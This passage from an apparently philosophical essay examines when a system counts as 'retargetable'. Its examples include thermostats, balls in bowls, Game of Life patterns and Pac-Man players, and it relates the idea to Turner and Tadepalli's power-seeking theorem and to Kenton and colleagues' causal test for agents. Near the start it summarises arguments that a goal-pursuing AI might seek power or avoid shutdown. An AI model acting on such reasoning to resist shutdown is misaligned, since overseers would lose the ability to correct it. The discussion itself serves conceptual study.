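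The theorem doesn't apply to a system with one fixed target, but it doesn't follow that the system won't seek power. The player that always picks the cherry has to stay alive to get it, which counts as seeking power in Turner and Tadepalli's sense. The player that always dies gives up every other option. Neither is steerable, so we can't tell which of the two a player is just by knowing that it can't be steered. Discovering that a system has a fixed target removes one argument for expecting it to seek power, without giving any reason to expect the opposite.

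If a system ignores its parameter and the formal condition from A to B fails, the system favours A. When A is the option that gives up power, this is a reason to expect the system not to seek power in that choice. But the system favours A because its target lies in A, not because the target is fixed, and someone has to discover where the target lies to know that the condition fails.

Some arguments for power-seeking don't count parameters. *The Veto Variable*, for example, starts from a single goal that takes time to achieve and argues that being shut down before finishing makes success less likely. That argument requires an agent competent enough to reason about its own goals, which excludes balls and heaters, but it doesn't require that anyone could have given the agent a different goal.

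### Counting systems instead of settings

Counting can still help someone who doesn't know which fixed-target system they are dealing with. Suppose there are three Pac-Man players. One always dies, one always takes the cherry and one always takes the apple. If someone picks a player at random, with equal chances, the probability that the player takes a fruit is 2/3. This is the same proportion as for the maximizer's settings, but here it is a proportion of players, and it is a probability because each player is equally likely to be picked.

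Whether equal chances are reasonable depends on where the systems come from. Thorstad disputes the argument that slightly different training could easily have given an agent some permuted version of its values, so one that prefers to be shut down is merely lucky. In his counterexample, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four acts, 18 rank a crime first, but it would be absurd to conclude that he had a three-in-four chance of becoming someone who prefers crime. Adding more crimes would raise the proportion without making him any more likely to commit one.

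His reply relies on moral learning, a process that favours some values over others. The same point applies to simpler systems. A potter can put a bowl's lowest point almost anywhere, but nearly always puts it near the middle. Anyone predicting where a ball will come to rest in an unfamiliar bowl should therefore consider how people make bowls. A more even spread of probability would be justified if the process set targets without regard to what they were.

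The three players also show how easily a choice among fixed-target systems can look like a retargetable system. If the parameter is the player's number, then "run the player with this number" is non-vacuously 2-fold retargetable from death to fruit, because swapping 1 with either 2 or 3 replaces death with a fruit. But each player keeps its target, and changing the number changes the outcome by putting a different player in the game.

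## When has a system been retargeted rather than replaced?

A ball in a bowl will settle in a different place if someone swaps the bowl for one whose lowest point is further left. If that counts as retargeting, every system is retargetable, because a large enough change can turn any system into one with a different target. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise a version of this worry about Flint's proposal. They doubt it can pick out the part of a system that makes decisions, since changing almost any variable in a causal model changes the outcome.

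Calling the change a parameter doesn't help by itself. Take any two systems, with rules F₁ and F₂, and define

F(x, θ) = F₁(x) if θ = 1, and F₂(x) if θ = 2.

This is a single rule with one parameter, and changing θ from 1 to 2 changes the target whenever the two systems have different targets. The numbered Pac-Man players worked the same way. The word "retargetable" distinguishes some systems from others only if we limit which changes count, and writers on the subject have set different limits.

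### Flint's microscopic change

Flint counts a system as retargeted only if a physically microscopic change turns it into an equally robust optimizing system with a different target set. The robot that carries a vase passes this test because new coordinates take up only a few memory registers. In another of Flint's examples, a robot makes sure a ball reaches the bottom of a valley. Flipping the sign of a critical computation would make this robot carry the ball to the highest point instead.

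Most microscopic changes to a robot have no such effect. One flipped bit in the wrong memory cell, or one cut wire, can leave it inert. Flint notes that adding the robot to the valley gives the system many new microscopic ways to fail. These changes do not count as retargeting under the requirement of equal robustness, since a broken robot has no new target.

A ball alone in a valley fails the test, because in general no microscopic change will make it roll to a different place. A speck of glue on the slope might stop a slow ball that rolls over it, but a ball that misses the glue still reaches the bottom, so the glue doesn't create an equally robust system with a new target.

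Flint calls a tree an intermediate case. To make it grow leaves of a different shape, someone would have to change the DNA in all of its cells at once, which would take an enormous number of microscopic changes. Cutting off a branch is a much larger change in one place, but it doesn't retarget the tree, which keeps growing towards one of the many full-grown shapes in its target set.

The verdict on the tree depends on when the change happens. Every tree that grows from seed was once a single fertilized cell, and an edit to that cell's DNA would pass into all the later cells. The verdict also depends on how we describe the target. If the target set contains every full-grown tree, a tree with oddly shaped leaves is still in it, and the edit hasn't changed the target. Flint's verdict presupposes a target set that specifies leaf shape.

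### Turner's single parameter

Turner says he uses "retargetability" in a sense similar to Flint's, but he doesn't think "microscopic" matters for his purposes. He instead requires that the change be to a single parameter of the policy-selection procedure, which picks the rule by which the system acts. This could be a planner that compares possible plans, or a training algorithm.

The two limits can give different results. If engineers train a neural network twice with different reward functions, nearly every number in the two trained networks may differ. Turning one network into the other would take a vast number of changes, yet the engineers changed only one parameter of the training algorithm. Under Turner's version, this counts as retargeting the algorithm.

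In his version, whether a system can be retargeted also depends on which parameter is changed. Turner gives imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy demonstrations, as an example of a procedure that a utility function cannot retarget. Changing the utilities has no effect because the procedure doesn't use them, but new demonstrations would give it something else to copy.

The weakness of this approach is that what counts as a "single" parameter depends on how numbers are grouped. Turner counts a utility function over a million outcomes as one parameter, though it consists of a million numbers. By the same standard, the number that selects a Pac-Man player is also one parameter.

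This matters little for Turner's purposes. The theorem concerns how a procedure's choices are distributed over its parameter settings, and the count is the same whether a new setting adjusts one machine or substitutes another. The difference does matter to someone with a particular system. A designer who could have built any of three players learns something from the count, but if someone owns the player that always dies, the fact that another player would go for the cherry doesn't give them a way to make theirs do so.

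### Small changes in the Game of Life

The AI safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to make Flint's notions exact in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. John Conway's Game of Life is an endless grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Any machine in this world is an arrangement of live cells, so the rules don't mark where a system ends and its surroundings begin.

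Krakovna and Kumar draw that boundary themselves. They represent the system as a pattern p and place it on a board c, called a context, overwriting whatever c had in that spot. A goal P is a set of board states, and p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if the board eventually reaches a state in P from every context in C.

The pattern p is then retargetable for a set G of possible goals if there is a set of contexts C such that, for every goal Pᵢ in G, a small change turns p into a pattern pᵢ that is robust for Pᵢ within C. The requirement that C be the same for all the goals takes the place of Flint's phrase "equally robust". A pattern is more retargetable when G contains more goals or more interesting ones, when the changes are smaller, or when C is larger.

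The first example uses a glider, a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the board, and a glider gun, a pattern that keeps emitting gliders. There are four possible goals, each of which is to have a glider in a particular quadrant of the board. Rotating the gun makes it fire into a different quadrant. The contexts are boards where everything else is motionless and doesn't touch the gun or block its gliders in any of its four orientations.

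The other example is a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Enthusiasts have built Turing machines out of Game of Life cells. If the machine computes a function f, writing x on the input tape sets the goal of having f(x) on the output tape. A different input can set a different goal, but if f returns 0 for every input, the goal is always the same and the machine has a fixed target with respect to its input.

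To judge whether a change is small, Krakovna and Kumar suggest counting the cells that change, measuring the area in which they change, or using the Kolmogorov complexity of the change, which is the length of the shortest program that would produce it. A new input on the tape is small by all three measures. Rotating the gun is small by the third, since "rotate by a quarter-turn" is a short instruction, but it moves nearly all of the 36 live cells in the best-known gun. The next table applies two of the measures to these examples and some earlier ones.

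| Change | Alters few parts? | Short to describe? |
|---|---|---|
| New coordinates in the robot's memory | yes | yes |
| New input on the Turing machine's tape | yes | yes |
| Quarter-turn of the glider gun | no | yes |
| New leaf gene in every cell of a tree | no | yes |
| Bowl moved ten centimetres to the left | no | yes |

If only the number of altered parts matters, neither the tree nor the gun counts as retargetable. If only the length of the description matters, both do, but so does the ball in the bowl, because "move the whole bowl" is as short an instruction as "rotate the gun." Krakovna and Kumar say that they have several candidate measures but none that is clearly correct.

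### Robustness against retargetability

The same essay suggests that it may be hard for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable. If a small change to p gives it a new goal, something else on the board can make that change too. A stray glider that hits the input tape can alter the input, and the Turing machine will then compute the wrong thing without any sign of malfunction. Krakovna and Kumar list the extent of this trade-off among their open questions.

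If all changes are measured on one scale, and the smallest change that gives a system a new target has size r, then the system can't keep its old target through every change of size r. Suppose the vase robot stores its coordinates in three places and follows the majority. It keeps its target if any one copy is wrong, but the owner now has to rewrite two copies to send the vase somewhere else. With 101 copies, the robot withstands 50 errors and the owner has to rewrite 51. Similarly, damage to the DNA of a few of a tree's cells hardly affects its growth, for the same reason that a gardener can't reshape its leaves by editing a few cells.

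This limit applies to the worst change of a given size, and a typical change may be harmless. Suppose the robot accepts new coordinates only with a secret 128-bit code, and nothing else can alter that part of its memory. A random string has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of matching the code, while the owner can simply type it in. The robot is then easy to retarget on purpose and almost immune to accidental retargeting. But it has no protection against a thief who has learned the code, so the tension remains when someone deliberately tries to change the target.

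These verdicts also depend heavily on the choice of contexts. Krakovna and Kumar count the Turing machine as robust because they allow only motionless surroundings that don't touch it. If they allowed boards with gliders heading for the tape, it would not count as robust.

### Where in the system the target lies

One can also ask where a change has to occur, rather than measuring it. A commenter on Flint's essay noticed that changes to the early parts of a control loop move its target more easily than changes to the later parts. In a heating system, a new dial setting or a tampered sensor changes the final temperature, but a more powerful heating element doesn't. The commenter wondered whether a goal is located at the last place in the causal chain where a change still moves the target.

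The square-root program partly supports this. Changing its constant 2 moves the target, and that constant comes early in the chain, where it feeds into the slope that determines the correction to the estimate. The step size comes later and doesn't affect the target. Doubling it is like fitting a stronger heating element.

But some changes late in the chain do move the point where the program settles. Adding 0.0015 to every correction makes it settle at 1.5 instead of √2, where the slope is zero. At 1.5 the slope is exactly 1.5, and one thousandth of that cancels the addition. The program still recovers from disturbances as it did before. By the commenter's rule, the goal would then lie in the line of code that applies the correction, even though that line contains no description of a square root. The rule is a useful hint about where to look for a target, but what a change does matters as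 well as where it occurs.

### The causal test for agents

Kenton and colleagues use behaviour under experiment as the criterion instead of physical size. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks water as well as anything designed for the purpose, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit, by contrast, would set different ones if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

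Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The first row of the table gives the mouse's chances of getting the cheese, and the other rows give them after an experimenter changes one of the two probabilities.

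| Situation | Chance if it goes left | Chance if it goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Cheese on the left with probability 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Slips to the opposite side with probability 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that learns about either change, for instance through repeated trials, will switch from right to left. A further experiment shows that it wants the cheese for its own sake and cares where it stands only as a means to the cheese. If the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of its position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice.

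This avoids the emptiness problem, since nearly any change to the world alters the outcome but only some systems change their policy in response. However, it tests for something other than retargetability. A thermostat is easy to retarget with its dial, but if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the device on in a cold room and make the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that an existing thermostat isn't an agent. The mouse passes their test even if nothing could make it want anything but cheese.

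Moving the cheese sends the mouse to a different square. Whether this retargets the mouse depends on whether its target is a square or the cheese. This can't be determined from the model, which uses a single probability to describe how reaching the right-hand square leads to utility. Moving the cheese to the left would change that probability in the same way as giving the mouse a preference for the left-hand square.

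Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the results also depend on which variables the model includes. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, their procedure labels the mouse's position as what the mouse values. The results also depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. Designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known that the device would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a reinforcement learning training process, but the finished policy generally fails the test on its own.

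### Formal work since 2022

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this relativity to agency as a whole. They argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing its boundary, the variables that identify the source of its actions, a standard for what counts as a meaningful goal, and a standard for what counts as adapting. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. In one of their examples, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° looks as if it has that goal. A working thermostat with its dial at 20° would look the same. Turning the dial tells them apart, because only the working one changes its target. Retargeting can therefore reveal differences that can't be seen at one setting, even if someone has to choose which dial to turn.

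Goal-directedness scores don't fill this gap. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a policy by how well we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it optimizes a given utility function. The paper notes that a policy that does as badly as possible by that function can score as high as one that does well. So if someone flips the sign in the valley robot, the ball goes to the top, but the robot's score for "ball at the bottom" may stay the same. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that such behavioural definitions are too permissive, since without further conditions they make any agent goal-directed towards things that it can't influence.

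*General agents contain world models* (2025) builds retargetability into its definition of an agent, which is a rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. The definition also sets a failure rate δ, which limits how far the agent may fall short of an optimal one on any goal up to a given complexity. With δ = 0.1, the agent's probability of achieving each such goal must be at least 90% of an optimal agent's. This gives an exact meaning to "still works as well" after a change of target. The definition applies only to systems that take a goal as an input, so we can't use it to decide whether a ball or a tree has one.

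*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that strengthens the causal test. Under certain regularity assumptions, if an agent adapts well enough to every local change in its environment, its responses determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility. The agent's utility function stays the same across these changes. Adapting well therefore requires a good deal of information about the world, but not a replaceable goal.

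Biology has a counterpart to the fixed-target system. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) considers a family of systems, one for each value of a parameter λ, and examines whether a target set and its basin survive when λ changes. If they survive for every λ in the family, the system has a fixed target with respect to λ. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on the family chosen, and the condition is harder to meet when the family is larger.

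### Verdicts that depend on the choice of parameter

Some changes don't count as retargeting, no matter where one draws the line between system and parameter. A ball pushed up the side of an ordinary bowl still has the same target, because it rolls back to the same point. Cutting the robot's wires leaves it with no target at all.

Other verdicts depend on which parameter values are on the list. A system that is retargetable in the plain sense stays retargetable as the list grows, because the two values that gave different targets are still on it. A fixed-target system may become retargetable, since a single new value may move its target. Changing the vase robot's coordinates once and watching where the vase goes is therefore enough to show that the robot is retargetable. Showing that a system has a fixed target takes more work, because one has to specify which changes are on the list and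 show that none of them changes the target.

The theorem's condition is different, because adding a parameter to the list can break it. Suppose the Pac-Man maximizer, which is retargetable from death to fruit under this condition, gains a switch that makes it choose death whatever the utilities are. It is still retargetable in the plain sense, because changing the utilities changes what it picks when the switch is off. But the condition requires a single permutation of the utilities that turns every death-favouring setting into a fruit-favouring one. No permutation does this when the switch is on, so the maximizer no longer meets the condition once the switch is on the list.

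For the ball, the answer depends on whether the list includes the bowl's shape and position. Flint leaves them off because changing them takes more than a microscopic alteration. Turner's version would include them if some procedure took them as a parameter. The Game of Life definition would include them under one measure of size and exclude them under another. On all three accounts, the ball rolls to the lowest point of whatever bowl it is in.

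## Can a thermostat or a ball in a bowl be retargeted?

How far a thermostat's dial can move its target depends on the rest of the heating system, as an example with invented numbers shows.

### A thermostat with numbers

Suppose it is 5 °C outside. The heater would warm the room by 4 degrees per hour if no heat escaped. Escaping heat cools the room at an hourly rate of one-fifth of the difference between the inside and outside temperatures. At 25 °C that difference is 20 degrees, so the room loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it. The heater can therefore hold the room at most 20 degrees above the outside temperature.

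With the dial at 21, the room settles at 21 whether it starts cold or hot. To keep it there, the heater runs 80% of the time, replacing the 3.2 degrees the room loses each hour. The table shows the effects of various changes.

| Dial | Other change | Room settles at | Heater runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | none | 21 °C | 80% of the time |
| 21 | sensor reads 2 degrees low | 23 °C | 90% |
| 21 | heater twice as strong | 21 °C | 40% |
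| 21 | −5 °C outside | 15 °C | 100% |
| 28 | none | 25 °C | 100% |
| 28 | heater twice as strong | 28 °C | 57.5% |

In each case the room settles at the lower of two temperatures:

min(dial setting + sensor error, outside temperature + heater's reach).

The sensor error is the number of degrees by which the sensor reads too low, and the heater's reach is 20 degrees, or 40 for the stronger heater. (The system has no cooling, so a dial setting below the outside temperature leaves the room at the outside temperature.)

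A faulty sensor moves the target the same way the dial does. If the dial is set to 21 degrees and the sensor reads 2 degrees low, the heater stays on until the room reaches 23, when the sensor reads 21. Someone who measured only the room's temperature couldn't tell this fault from an accurate sensor with the dial at 23.

Doubling the heater's strength warms the room from 15 to 21 degrees in about 1.1 hours instead of 4.6, but the room still stops warming at 21. This fits the earlier observation that changing a control loop's sensor moves its target more easily than changing its heater.

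The pattern fails when the dial is set to 28. The sensor never reads 28, so the heater stays on and the room settles at 25, where heat gain equals heat loss. Every setting from 25 to 30 gives the same result, so over that range the thermostat is a fixed-target system with respect to its dial, although a stronger heater would move the target.

A thermostat with its dial too high also stops regulating. Suppose someone leaves on a lamp that adds 0.4 degrees per hour. With the dial at 21, the heater runs 70% of the time instead of 80%, and the room stays at 21. With the dial at 28, the heater is still on all the time, and the room settles at 27 instead of 25. If someone briefly opens a window, the room still returns to 27, but it does so the way a ball returns to the bottom of a bowl, without the heater switching on or off.

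The exact figure of 21 is a simplification. In *Reflections on Cybernetics*, Ernst von Glasersfeld (2000) describes a thermostat that controls both a heater and a cooler. If its thermometer were extremely sensitive and it had a single switching point, it would alternate endlessly between heating and cooling. Designers therefore leave a gap around the dial setting in which neither device comes on. The target set is then a narrow band of temperatures, and the dial moves the whole band.

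### Does a dial bring the theorem back?

In a system with one target, there is nothing useful to count when applying Turner and Tadepalli's theorem. A thermostat has many settings that produce different results, so these can be counted. The count below is an illustration that isn't from their paper, though it resembles their procedure with six numbered settings.

Let the parameter be one of the 20 whole-degree settings from 11 to 30 °C. Outcome set A contains the room temperatures from 11 to 15 °C, and B contains those from 16 to 30 °C. Five settings favour A and the other 15 favour B, including the top five, which leave the room at 25 °C.

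The thermostat also meets the formal condition. Swapping settings 11 to 15 with 16 to 20 turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B, and so does swapping them with 21 to 25 or with 26 to 30. No two of these swaps send settings that favour A to the same setting, so the thermostat is 3-fold retargetable from A to B. The theorem then implies that at least three times as many settings favour B as favour A, and the actual counts are 15 and 5.

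But this only shows that most of the settings are warm. In Pac-Man, the larger set of outcomes was related to power because the player had to stay alive to reach any of them. Warm and cool rooms don't differ in this way. With 5 °C outside, every setting on the list needs a working heater, and no setting makes the thermostat protect its electricity supply or acquire anything. Warmer settings use more electricity, but this consumes a resource rather than gaining one.

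A warm room also keeps no more outcomes reachable than a cool one, so it does not meet Turner and Tadepalli's requirement for seeking power. If someone turns the dial, the warm room can cool to 11 degrees and the cool room can warm to 25.

Suppose the dial also has an "off" position. If A now contains only "off" and B contains the 20 temperatures, the count favours B by 20 to 1, and every outcome in B depends on the thermostat staying on. This looks more like the Pac-Man case, except that the thermostat still doesn't choose to stay on. If someone turns the dial to "off", the heater stops and the room cools to 5. The count covers dial positions that a person selects, while the argument about power concerns a system whose parameter influences whether it acts to stay on.

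So the theorem applies to the thermostat and its inequality holds, but the conclusion about power does not follow. For it to follow, the system must have many possible targets, and reaching most of them must depend on an earlier step, such as avoiding the ghost, that the system can either take or not take.

### Who sets the reference value?

The thermostat was a standard example in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Cyberneticians call its dial setting a reference value. Von Glasersfeld (1979), in *Cybernetics, Experience, and the Concept of Self*, divides the thermostat into a sense organ, a reference value that someone has set, and a comparator that produces an error signal when the sense organ's reading differs from the reference value.

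Von Glasersfeld borrows a distinction from the cyberneticist Gordon Pask between a purpose *for* a device and a purpose *in* it. The purpose for a thermostat is what its user wants, such as a room at 21 °C. The purpose in the thermostat is to eliminate a difference between two values. Von Glasersfeld adds that the thermostat knows nothing about rooms or desirable temperatures.

Whether a thermostat is retargetable depends on how we describe the outcome. If we describe it as a room temperature, the thermostat is retargetable, because the user can change what the device is for by turning the dial from 21 to 19. If we describe it as the difference between the reading and the reference value, the target is zero at every setting the heater can reach, so the device's own purpose stays the same.

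With the faulty sensor, the room settles at 23 when the dial is set to 21, which the user sees as a malfunction. Within the control loop, however, the reading still equals the reference value, and the system recovers from disturbances as well as it did before. The fault has unintentionally retargeted the system, in the plain sense of the word.

Some regulators have no dial. Von Glasersfeld mentions an oil lamp that Philon of Byzantium built in the third century BC, in which the level of oil in the burner controlled how much oil flowed in from a reservoir. The maker of such a device builds in its purpose and sets its reference value. That value still comes from outside the device, but changing it may mean rebuilding the device.

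A second control system can also adjust the reference value. Von Glasersfeld describes hierarchies in which one level has the goal of setting the goal for another. Suppose a controller adjusts the thermostat's dial so that the heater runs for 12 hours a day, and that much heating keeps the room 10 °C warmer than the air outside. The controller then settles on a dial setting of 15 °C when it is 5 °C outside, and 21 °C when it is 11 °C outside.

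In this larger system, the dial no longer sets the target. If someone turns it from 15 to 25 °C by hand, the heater runs for more than 12 hours, and the controller turns the dial back down. The dial setting is now part of the state because it changes as the system runs. The parameter is the 12-hour limit. When it is 5 °C outside, raising the limit to 18 hours warms the room from 15 to 20 °C. A dial that retargets a thermostat may therefore have no lasting effect on a system that contains the thermostat. To retarget the whole system, someone has to find the value that nothing inside it corrects.

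### Connecting a thermostat to something else

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that a thermostat can also be redirected by attaching it to a different sensor and a different output device, so that it regulates the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train. The mechanism has no concept of heat or of a room, even though we can predict what it will do by treating it as if it believed the room was too cold and wanted it warmer. Dennett called this method the intentional stance and argued that it works for many systems.

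Suppose a thermostat's temperature sensor produces 0.1 volts per degree, so a dial setting of 21 corresponds to 2.1 volts. Suppose we then replace the sensor with a float that produces 0.1 volts for every 10 litres in a tank, and the heater with a pump, but leave the dial and the comparator unchanged. As long as the tank loses water steadily, the mechanism now keeps it at 210 litres.

It's less clear that this counts as retargeting. The comparator works as before and now controls something else, which suggests that it does. But the system that held the room at 21 no longer exists, since the room has lost its heating. If the system is the comparator, two new connections have retargeted it, but if the system is the heated room, the change destroyed one system and created another.

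Dennett imagined giving a thermostat more connections to the world. It could have an eye that recognizes people huddled and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It might also choose its fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device less suitable for controlling anything other than a room's temperature, until we can't find another place where it would work.

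Dennett used this to explain how an internal state comes to be about something in particular. The richer device is harder to reassign by changing its connections, but his argument doesn't imply that its reference value is harder to change. It might hold a room at 19 degrees as easily as at 21. If its thermometer started reading 2 degrees low, however, the target might no longer move, because the eye could detect that the occupants were too hot and a suitable design could then discount the thermometer. Extra senses can thus protect a target against a change in one sensor without making the dial any less effective.

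Dennett counted thermostats among the systems that we can treat as having beliefs and desires, if only as the simplest cases. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes the stricter condition that such a description must unify facts that a mechanical explanation leaves separate. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food unifies them. The thermostat in the example above always switches its heater on because the sensor's reading is below the reference value. That mechanical explanation already covers every case, so saying that the thermostat "wants" something unifies nothing further. By this standard, a system can be easy to retarget and still give us no reason to speak of its desires.

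### Tilting the ball's landscape

To move the ball's target, someone has to change the surface the ball rolls on. Moving or reshaping the bowl is a large change, but a tilt can be very small.

Suppose the bowl's inner surface is part of a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres. Tilting the bowl by 1 degree moves its lowest point about 1.7 millimetres along the surface, and tilting it by a thousandth of a degree moves that point less than two thousandths of a millimetre. A microscopic change in this bowl's tilt therefore moves the ball's target only a microscopic distance. Whether that counts as a different target depends on how precisely we specify where the ball comes to rest.

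A surface with two hollows can behave very differently. Let the height at position x be

h(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − ax,

where a sets the tilt. Assume that friction is strong enough to stop the ball from coasting uphill. When a = 0, there are equally deep wells at x = −1 and x = 1, with a hill between them at x = 0. A ball released to the left of the hill settles at −1, and one released to the right settles at 1.

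Increasing a lowers the right side relative to the left. Wells and hilltops are the places where the slope is zero, which means that

x³ − x − a = 0.

This equation has three solutions when a is between about −0.385 and 0.385. As a rises towards 0.385 (exactly 2/(3√3)), the left well and the hilltop move towards each other. They meet at x ≈ −0.577 and disappear, leaving only the right well.

Just below that value, a tiny tilt makes a large difference. At a = 0.384, a ball released at x = −0.9 settles in the left well at about −0.60. At a = 0.386, the same ball rolls all the way to about 1.155. If we measure height and distance in the same units, the extra tilt is only about a tenth of a degree. (The surface is almost level around −0.577, so a real ball might stick there, but a slightly greater tilt would get it moving.)

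Flint's claim that a microscopic change cannot *generally* redirect a ball allows for this exception. But the ball is easy to retarget at a = 0.384 because even a small push can dislodge it from its old target in the left well. At a = 0, the ball has to climb 0.25 units to leave that well. At a = 0.384, it has to climb only about 0.00003 units, and a push of 0.05 units to the right is enough to get it out.

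The change is also hard to reverse. Once the ball is at 1.155, returning a to 0.384 restores the left well, but the ball stays on the right because the right well never disappeared. Tilting the ball back requires lowering a below −0.385, which removes the right well. This is a change of about 0.77, compared with the change of 0.002 that moved the ball to the right.

Pushing the ball over the hill, unlike tilting the surface, changes only the state. At a = 0, a push can move the ball from −1 to 1, where it stays, but both wells remain where they were. A second ball released at −0.9 therefore still settles at −1. If the surface is instead tilted to a = 0.386, the second ball ends up on the right.

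If we count both wells as one target set, the push moved the ball from one member of the set to another, while the tilt removed a member. So on a surface with several wells, a new resting place for the ball is not enough to show that anyone has retargeted the system.

A system driven by gravity doesn't necessarily have a fixed target, and a small change can redirect it without making it less reliable. In a railway hump yard, wagons roll down a slope onto one of many tracks. The points, movable rails that shift by about ten centimetres, determine which track a wagon takes. Once they are in place, each route is about as reliable as the others. Gravity also moves a ball in a bowl, but the bowl has no movable parts to select where the ball ends up.

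### Why many philosophers exclude the ball

Philosophers of biology argued about marbles in bowls long before anyone asked whether the marbles were retargetable. They wanted to know what makes a system, such as a woodpecker hunting for grubs, goal-directed. Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, began with two features. A system is *plastic* if it can reach a state from different starting points or by different paths, and *persistent* if it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from that state. In his example, the kidneys and muscles keep the blood's water content near 90%.

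The two features closely resemble Flint's definition of an optimizing system, and a marble in a bowl qualifies under either account. Flint accepts this, but Nagel did not. He thought the term "goal-directed" would be useless if it applied to nearly every process that reaches an equilibrium. He therefore added the condition that a system's variables must be independent, meaning that within limits any value of one can occur with any value of the others. Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls this condition somewhat obscure.

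Nagel illustrated the condition with the Watt governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine. The governor's arms spread as they spin faster, which reduces the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, because the connection between them comes from how the machine was assembled. For a marble in a bowl, gravity and the slope of the bowl determine the restoring force at each position, and nobody can disconnect the force from the position in the same way.

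Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tests several versions of this condition and some related proposals. He looks for a version that excludes marbles and pendulums but includes systems that are plainly goal-directed. The table lists the versions and his objections.

| Proposed condition | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | It admits a pendulum on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature |
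| At least two independent forces restore the state | It admits a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet |
| The independent restoring forces are also coordinated | It excludes the kidneys and muscles |
| Disturbing forces are independent of restoring forces | It excludes most systems that are goal-directed |
| They are independent apart from the balance that the system itself creates | It admits the marble in a bowl |
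| The link between disturbance and restoration is not simple and direct | It admits pendulums of any complexity |

Only the fifth condition relies on the governor. Bedau replies that someone can take a bowl apart too. If the bowl shatters, or someone slices off its sides, nothing balances the forces that push the marble away. The marble's return therefore depends on the structure of the system as well as on the law of gravity.

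Bedau argues against the sixth condition with the example of an absurd pendulum that hangs from a balloon by a rubber band. Its steel bob swings above an electromagnet, and the length of the rubber band depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. The mechanism is complicated and indirect, but Bedau sees no more of a goal in it than in an ordinary pendulum.

Retargetability separates the thermostat from the ball, but Bedau's method gives a reason to doubt that it is the missing condition for having a goal. Suppose his magnet sits to one side of the pendulum and a knob controls its strength. The knob determines where the bob comes to rest, so the pendulum is retargetable, but adding a knob seems no more likely to give it a goal than adding a magnet was.

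Bedau's own explanation is that the marble's behaviour has no value for anyone or anything. He imagines a creature with a marble-and-bowl organ that helps it keep its balance. The marble rolls as it would in any bowl, but it now contributes to a goal-directed system because the creature benefits. The same is true when people use a marble in a bowl to test whether a surface is stable. The marble's target stays the same in both cases, and there is still no parameter that could change it. If Bedau is right, a system that can't be retargeted can still be part of something goal-directed, and being retargetable isn't enough to make a system goal-directed.

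His account agrees with the cybernetic view that a thermostat's goal belongs to its user, but it makes goal-directedness a poor guide to what a system will do. A thermostat in an abandoned house will still bring the room back to 21 degrees after a window blows open, even if it benefits nobody. To predict the temperature, we need to know the dial setting, the accuracy of the sensor and the strength of the heater, but not whether anyone benefits from the warmth.

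Okasha agrees that attempts to define goal-directedness by behaviour have arguably failed. He thinks we may project goals onto nature because certain processes remind us of conscious effort. If goal-directedness is objective, he thinks its most promising basis is an inner state that represents the goal and helps bring it about. For example, the system could compare this inner state with its actual state and change the actual state to match.

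A thermostat's reference value is something like a representation of its target, although whether a dial setting really represents a temperature is open to dispute. A ball in a bowl has no such value, and neither does a self-regulating heater without a dial. Thermostats are easy to retarget because someone can change the stored value without changing the rest of the mechanism.

Okasha also objects that behavioural definitions struggle with goals a system never reaches, as when a salmon heads for a stream that has dried up. The thermostat with its dial at 28 is a simple case. Its stored value is 28, but by Flint's definition its target is 25, because the room settles there. The room would also settle at 25 if the dial were set to 25. Doubling the heater's strength would reveal the difference, since the room would warm to 28 with the dial at 28 but stay at 25 with the dial at 25.

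## Can homeostats and living bodies be retargeted?

A thermostat has one dial, which changes its target, while the homeostat has hundreds of thousands of switch settings, none of which changes its target. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) used the homeostat to test an explanation of how animals learn. His standard example is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may sniff at the flames or walk almost into them, and it learns to sit at a comfortable distance only with experience.

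The explanation relies on what Ashby calls essential variables, which must stay within certain limits for an animal to survive. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one doesn't affect his survival, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon kill him. Ashby counts behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. For the kitten by the fire, the relevant variable is its skin temperature.

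### How the homeostat finds a stable setting

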